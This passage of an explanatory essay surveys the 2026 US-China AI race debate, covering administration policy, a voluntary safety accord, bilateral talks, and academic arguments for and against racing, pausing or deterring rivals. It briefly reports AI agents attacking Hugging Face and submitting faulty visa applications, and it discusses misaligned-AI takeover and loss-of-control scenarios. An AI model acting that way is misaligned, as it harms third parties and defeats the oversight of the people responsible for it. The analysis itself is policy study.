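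People who fear AI itself can make the same argument with a larger loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of a global loss of control from 1% to 3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is the better choice, because it cuts the first risk by ten percentage points and raises the second by two. If loss of control is more than five times as bad, going slower is better. Someone who equates loss of control with extinction may well think it is that much worse, since extinction would destroy the United States along with everyone else.

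Defenders of racing can therefore accept that AI carries some risk and argue that racing adds little to it, or that China would very likely win without a race. Trump instead says that the feared events won't happen. This avoids comparing the risk of racing with the risk of losing, but many AI researchers do not share his confidence.

He has also said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. This makes sense for some of them, since a dominant America could refuse to sell dangerous systems and could press other countries to accept its standards. But a leading country is still exposed to accidents in its own laboratories, and may be the first to have them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

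### What a lead is for

Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead, but Amodei wants to use part of that lead for safety work. Trump opposes slowing development because America might lose its lead, as Kumari notes in *AI slow down* (2026).

They also disagree about who should have the power to restrain AI companies. Amodei wants regulators with legal power to block a model, whereas Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Such a president could still act against a company. RedState reports that in June the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national-security grounds. It interprets Trump's remarks about Amodei as citing episodes like this to show that Washington can already police AI companies. This kind of discretion allows quick action, but a company can't know in advance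 what will trigger it.

People with opposite views of AI's dangers can support the same policy on chips. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which partly met a request Anthropic had made in May. An official who thinks only about national defeat has reason to support such controls, and so does a laboratory that wants time for safety research.

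Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to agree on. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open model on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. He also thinks China already leads in open models, and cites three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but the example shows why the meaning of "winning" matters, since a country has a reason to release its models if it wants them used everywhere and a reason to withhold them if it fears what a rival could do with them.

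### Safety measures from the same administration

The administration's actions have been less one-sided than its slogans. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. On 29 September, 16 days after dismissing warnings about "things that won't happen", Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had ordered the executive branch that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so in official American usage "super intelligence" now covers all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability.

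IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* sets out the accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
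4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn its steps into law.

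None of the four layers limits the pace of development, and the accord does not set a level of risk at which a company has to stop. In Axios, Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Still, a president who thought all the warnings were empty would have had little reason to ask for controls on alignment.

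On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. MeriTalk reports in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". He is considering mandatory incident reports, and cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said a company is responsible for what its product does, but he also wanted to avoid "holding people back".

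Incident reports make sense if AI accidents are real but recoverable, because others can use them to patch their systems and prevent a repeat. After a loss of control, they would come too late to help.

The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. The danger is again human enemies rather than a model that misbehaves by itself.

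### Talks with Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. Describing the wider dialogue on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the talks would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

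This is far from "nothing else would matter". If a Chinese victory were the only danger, America would have little reason to teach China how to test its models. The most likely explanation is that officials acknowledge the risks of accidents and military misunderstandings but do not think them large enough to justify slowing down. Bessent may also have adapted his words to each audience, since he made the September remarks at an event run by Breitbart News and the November ones to the National Committee on US-China Relations.

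The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi called for cooperation on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The difference matters because neither side can check a promise about "major" military actions until both agree on what counts as major.

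That day Trump also told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China objected to the new limits on remote access to chips, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An incident channel may be of limited use. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, but Beijing declined the call. Such a channel is also used only after something has gone wrong.

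### How China has responded

The Chinese government rejects the American description of the contest. After Trump's post of 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition", and said that technological progress affected the well-being of all humanity. According to the Mint column, Chinese officials also see American calls for everyone to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

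Some of this suspicion is understandable. Amodei wants China to accept limits on AI while America further restricts Chinese access to chips, and Bessent wants cooperation on safety while America stays ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably ask what they would gain from a safety agreement that preserved their disadvantage.

Talk of victory also gives China a reason to compete harder. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". According to NDTV Profit, he gave this as the reason for China's own push for AI leadership. Gao does not speak for the government, but he and Bessent make much the same argument, each citing the rival country's ambition to justify his own country's.

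China's official safety policy is more cautious. In September China released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Officially, then, China takes seriously a possibility that Trump seems to think won't happen. The Mint columnist thinks Beijing published the framework in English for Western readers, so it is better evidence of how China wants others to see its policy than of what its laboratories do. But the industry has voiced similar concerns. A recent paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

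Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, drew a different lesson from the American incidents. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the same kind of risk, and said that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". According to the column, which cites Reuters, he also acknowledged the need for balance. His argument has some merit, because developers learn about some failures only by building systems capable of them, and Amodei made a similar point about the weak models of 2023. But Chinese companies could also learn from American incident reports and shared testing methods, which the new dialogue is supposed to provide, without first building equally dangerous models.

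## The case that catastrophic risk forbids racing

Other researchers accept that advanced AI could determine which country dominates the world, and conclude that no country should race to build it. They argue that even a government that cared only about its own survival would prefer a mutual halt, provided it had enough reason to think its rival would stop too.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, borrow two assumptions from people who want America to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a racing country must avoid war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

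Racing risks war because nuclear deterrence works only while each side can retaliate. If American superintelligence might take that ability away from China, China has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Good security can make an attack more likely, because if China can't keep up by stealing the model's weights, attacking may look like its only option.

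Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race. America might hide the project, but China would probably notice the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

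This is awkward for Amodei and Aschenbrenner, because the long lead they want would also give a frightened rival the most reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage increases the danger of losing control of AI in two ways, though they do not estimate the probability of losing control. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would also have to pull ahead of every rival's AI, which probably means improving so fast that researchers have little time to develop new control methods.

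A race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America. Even if America kept control, a few people in a company or the security services would hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and a coup would become much easier.

These dangers are not enough to show that a country should hold back alone. In an example with invented figures, America estimates a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead, even though this risks everybody's lives. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision.

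### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing turn this into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

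Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the trust dilemma in steps. The table shows how much one country values each outcome, first as they think supporters of racing see it, then after they revise the values twice. The last column gives Katzke and Futerman's values.

| Outcome | Supporters of racing | After counting risks and doubts | After adding cooperation | Katzke and Futerman |
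|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they list five kinds:

1. A misaligned AI takes over.
2. Whoever controls an obedient AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
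3. A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting there first.
4. Rapid disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
5. People gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Better alignment research directly addresses only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves less time to put them in place.

A race also makes alignment research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This is compatible with Amodei's point that researchers learn more from stronger models, since slower development would give them more time with those models too.

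Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of the race would dominate. A small lead in capability might not be enough to dominate, and a large one would be hard to keep. They report that AI companies generally reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, while only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-resourced state spies. Extremely fast AI progress could widen the lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its system.

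At this stage, racing does no better than holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3), but it still does better if the rival races (1 against 0). They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that it is no longer better in both cases. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their conclusion depends on the next change, in which they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could produce shared safety methods and reduce the chance of war.

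The table can also show how much trust each version requires. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With the values after cooperation, holding back has an expected value of 5*p* and racing has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is above one-third. With Katzke and Futerman's values, the threshold is only one-ninth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on the order of the values rather than their size, but the threshold depends on their size. The models show that a stable agreement is possible, but not how strict its inspections would have to be.

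Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they deny that anyone is certain to race. In July 2025 they thought no race to artificial general intelligence had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. American policy has since become more competitive, so this part of their case is now weaker.

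### If AI is less decisive

Katzke and Futerman's argument weakens if AI improves gradually and its benefits spread. Other countries could build similar systems and remain roughly equal in military strength. America would have less need to race, but China would have less reason to attack, and an uncontrolled system would be less able to defeat everyone. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so they need not object to ordinary commercial competition.

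Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing is harder to make if AI gives the leader a large but not overwhelming advantage, for instance in hacking. China might not go to war over that, and America could gain enough from being ahead to make racing worthwhile. Their partial answer is that society could still collapse under repeated disruptions, or gradually hand power to machines, without any country gaining a decisive advantage. But these dangers are hard to estimate and may not outweigh the benefits of a lead.

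The risk of war depends on what governments believe, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders take Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" literally, they may treat an American project as a mortal threat even if it would have produced nothing decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

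### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept part of this case. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company with a large defence contract, at the time. They would let countries compete in AI but use the threat of sabotage to deter any of them from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw its rival nearing superintelligence could sabotage the project covertly, attack it openly through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They argue that no government would seek a monopoly, since each would expect this response.

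This plan relies on the threat of attack to prevent a race, the same threat that Katzke and Futerman cite as a reason not to race. It requires no treaty, but both sides must recognise which projects would provoke an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could delay dangerous AI systems, but probably not prevent them permanently. Sabotage does not stop better algorithms and chips from spreading, and these may eventually let a country build dangerous systems without a giant data centre. If developers became good at keeping out spies and hackers, a rival could stop them only with missiles. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM would be worse than a race, which also raises the risk of nuclear war.

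### Leicht's objection

In March 2025, a week after the strategy appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht questioned its assumption that decisions about AI will move from companies and civilian officials to the national-security establishment. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he wrote that this shift, which he calls "securitisation", was avoidable and that people who called it inevitable were helping to bring it about.

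He pointed out that AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. Trump talked almost entirely about civilian uses when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI. China's government also seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than military contractors.

Leicht argued that the prediction suits several groups. Established developers could gain government contracts that shut out new rivals, defence companies could gain business, and safety advocates could win over Republicans who dislike ordinary regulation. Others then rewrite their proposals to fit the expected change, which makes that change more likely. He feared the result would be more secrecy, less democratic control and a military race in which developers cut corners.

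Defenders of the strategy could reply that governments will fear a decisive technology whatever anyone calls it. Leicht partly concedes this. He says that an external shock could bring in the security services, and that some level of capability would make intervention almost necessary.

The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fit both accounts. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Officials were reacting to the models' capabilities, which supports the reply. But they chose a national-security measure, and years of talk about a race may have made that choice easier.

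### Proposals for a mutual halt

People have proposed several ways to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme for companies: if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, and the others pause related work while they investigate. Antitrust law is a major obstacle to this scheme. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The call gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

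The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has gone further towards a working agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without risks such as extinction, war and malicious use.

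The ban on research deals with a weakness in limits on computing power. Better algorithms could let a small project do what once required a large one, so a fixed limit would gradually permit more dangerous models. But the research ban would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a giant data centre much more easily than research on algorithms.

### Could anyone verify it?

The main objection to all these plans is that a rival would cheat. Katzke and Futerman answer that a country in a trust dilemma has little reason to cheat unless it expects the other side to. Inspections therefore only have to make each side confident enough in the other's compliance to comply itself, and that level of confidence could be well below certainty.

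They also distinguish a treaty on superintelligence from one on AI in general, which they think would fail. Inspectors need to see enough to detect a violation, but a government will refuse inspections that would expose its military secrets. The problem is worst when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is already widespread, as with ordinary AI. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centres, and that no economy would depend on it yet. Governments could watch these sites by satellite and use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips.

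This answer is weaker if companies approach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, because the same data centre could then both serve customers and train a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Proponents disagree about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war may be enough by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want very strong enforcement, perhaps beginning with severe economic sanctions, but say that few concrete proposals exist.

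All of this assumes that leaders believe in the dangers. A president who thinks loss of control "won't happen" may see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, and better inspections would not change his mind. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Leicht is more pessimistic, and a later post on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, suggests that the conditions for preventive international governance might never arise.

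### The staff letter

Many people at leading AI companies now want the companies to be able to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, employees published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the signatory list saved that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,200.

The letter says the companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

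The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders fear an uncontrolled race, but not that they think racing is already wrong.

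Pachocki later went further in an essay quoted by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of working on the initial training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

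He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he feared that the company would have to cut corners later, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify going faster. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

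International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon sees no risk of extinction from current models. He fears a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His reply confirms that at least one senior employee holds the belief Coxon described, but the estimate is one person's.

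Coxon wants AI companies to coordinate and has suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A halt that included China would also require an agreement with Beijing.

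## The case that catastrophic-risk claims lower safety standards

Supporters of a race and supporters of a halt often agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that such claims can do harm, because AI developers use the threat of extinction and the race with China to escape the safety standards that other dangerous technologies must meet. They focus mainly on military systems, but they expect low military standards to spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy.

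### How standards fall

The argument starts from the premise that no society has agreed how much harm from AI it will tolerate. Engineers therefore have no limit to design for, and developers have substituted their own judgment. Khlaaf and Myers West would object even if that judgment were good, because they agree with Starr that experts should estimate risks and the public should decide which to accept.

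Developers have also, they say, given new meanings to three terms from safety and security engineering.

| Term | Established meaning | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk to people, the environment and critical assets | A model's alignment with human intentions, or limits on its dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | A source of safety targets, or a safeguard in its own right |
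| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards |

The change in the meaning of "safety" matters most, because a system can work as intended and still hurt people. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records. The model follows instructions and refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but it occasionally leaves out an allergy. It might pass tests of alignment and dangerous capabilities. A safety engineer would want to know how often it omits an allergy, and whether anybody notices before the patient takes a drug they are allergic to.

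Khlaaf and Myers West therefore reject the idea of testing a model for safety in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can find military targets reliably. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. This seems too strict when a system replaces a person in a dangerous job, since a society might reasonably accept a machine that kills fewer people even if its mistakes are less predictable.

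The race with China becomes an excuse for skipping the older checks. If officials take rapid adoption as proof of America's lead, a demand for ordinary testing can look like helping China. An official who hears that a model has a "safety case" may also assume, because the term is familiar, that the model meets the military standard. Khlaaf and Myers West predict that America will end up with unreliable systems that its enemies can exploit. They call this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle because fear of falling behind China leads to decisions that weaken America.

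Governments have changed their vocabulary too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a narrower focus, because "safety" covers harm in general and "security" usually implies an attacker. It also acknowledged that the change may be only in name.

### Google DeepMind's "safety case"

The paper's most detailed example is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Khlaaf and Myers West quote its description of "a robustness target set based on a safety case" and say that this reverses the proper order. In the earlier example of a chemical tank, engineers derived the valve's target from the rate of gas releases society tolerates, and a safety case would then show that the valve met it. If a company bases the target on the safety case, it decides both how safe its product has to be and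 whether the product is safe enough.

They also criticise DeepMind for treating a safety case as a mitigation. A valve reduces the risk of a gas release, but a document arguing that the valve works reduces that risk only if someone finds and fixes a fault while writing it.

The valve's target also depends on how often the tank overfills, which engineers work out in a hazard analysis that forms part of the safety case. DeepMind could be doing something similar if it sets a stricter target for a more capable model, so the complaint about the order is less damaging than it appears. But the engineers started from a tolerated rate of gas releases, while the passage from DeepMind refers only to factors like the model's capability and where it will be used. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether the target is strict enough.

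The charge that "catastrophe" has no definition is only partly fair. Khlaaf and Myers West make this criticism of works including a 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. But according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), that paper defines catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This definition specifies the severity of the event, though a harm-based threshold would also need its probability.

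### Commercial models in surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policymakers worry about the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons AI might help to build and overlook its existing military uses. The paper focuses on intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which includes finding people to watch or attack. Microsoft, for example, pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the US military as a battlefield tool. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised a system that wrote targeting reports from public sources, which often contain errors and disinformation.

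They trace much of the danger to personal data. Developers train general-purpose models partly on information about civilians, which they scrape from the web or get from data brokers. Such information can help an army find people as well as help an advertiser reach them.

The policies of the time did little about this. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological. Almost no model had reached the higher threshold, so the armed forces could use existing models without triggering the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Khlaaf and colleagues also consider it futile to protect model weights, because an attacker can extract some of a model's training data, or train a copy on its answers, just by querying it.

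Anthropic's complaints about distillation suggest that copying a model by training on its outputs is a real problem. But someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and can remove its safeguards, so protecting the weights still has some value.

Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to treat personal information in training data as a national-security risk and to extend limits on the sale of such data to the models trained on it. They would also require the armed forces to trace the data and human labour behind the models they use. This may mean building military models separately from commercial ones, though Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a separate model would still make mistakes and could leak its data.

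*Mind the Gap* gives good reasons to think that policy neglected ISTAR, but weaker reasons to think that attention to CBRN caused the neglect. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether policymakers excluded ISTAR to weaken regulation or did not consider it. Four months after his order on AI, Biden signed another to keep Americans' bulk personal data from hostile countries. His administration could evidently attend to both CBRN and personal data, although the second order did not cover models trained on the data.

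A company can also worry about both. Anthropic, which often warns about biological weapons, refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for all "lawful purposes". According to Just Security, it insisted on keeping contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such limits would presumably still allow surveillance abroad and target lists that a person approves, which are among the uses *Mind the Gap* covers.

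### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that fear of catastrophe leads to bad policy, but they do not accuse anyone of co-opting safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

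Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the diagnosis the tool was supposed to predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to the bottom are an old problem that regulation can fix. Steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies once neglected safety because the harm fell on other people, and regulation made the companies responsible for it. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a product. They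 think a race to the bottom is less likely between countries, since a country that permits unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. That is plausible for a faulty medical device, but an uncontrolled AI system could harm people everywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further evidence might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability reflects how unpredictable the future is. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, because forecasters of an AI catastrophe can't count past cases, as a car insurer can, or calculate the odds, as a poker player can.

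They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means preparing to limit damage whatever causes it, for example by hardening computer networks or screening orders for materials that could go into a bioweapon. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they think would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, warns in its reply to critics that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience and may have to resort to harsher and less effective controls if they continue to neglect it.

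This only partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West. Both pairs would apply established safety regulation to particular uses of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. They also report that aviation regulators have held AI to existing standards, so standards have not fallen everywhere. And they think risk analysis before deployment suits AI poorly, so they would probably not support a plan that begins with an agreed risk threshold.

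*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. A favourable review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Who is asking for lower standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West support their claim about the race with several articles by people who want America to lead. One is *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, ask mainly for tighter export controls on chips. They welcome Trump's promise to cut "burdensome regulations", but that promise was about building data centres. They also want the government to assess the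 threats AI systems pose to national security.

They say that the government should use AI to improve national defence, but not how it should test the systems first. This fits the charge that they promote military adoption, but they don't ask for weaker tests. Two months later, Anthropic asked the White House to oversee national-security testing of AI models (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*).

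Another of their examples is *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that compares AI with the atomic bomb. The article is a short companion to the strategy of deterrence by sabotage. In a passage quoted by The Week, Hendrycks and Schmidt warn that rivals might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, says the full strategy centres on deterrence, nonproliferation and competition. Competition could involve rapid military adoption of AI, but threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project does not require America to weaken its own tests.

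Khlaaf and Myers West also quote Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety", which is better evidence that people can use race rhetoric to belittle safety. But Vance did not appeal to the risk of extinction. The paper combines two kinds of claim that often come from different people. Some officials stress the race and play down the danger of AI itself, while many people who fear extinction want development to slow down.

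The charge fits that last group badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a race endangers even the winner. Neither is asking the armed forces to adopt untested models. Khlaaf and Myers West nevertheless blame "AI safety"-focused organisations along with industry laboratories. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has spent much of his career studying existential risk at Cambridge, co-wrote one of the critiques of the race that they cite.

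Opponents of racing could still face a narrower criticism. If officials spend their limited time on loss of control, they may never set a tolerable error rate for a targeting system. That would be neglect, and proving it would require different evidence than proving that somebody used extinction risk as an excuse.

### Nuclear safety during the Cold War

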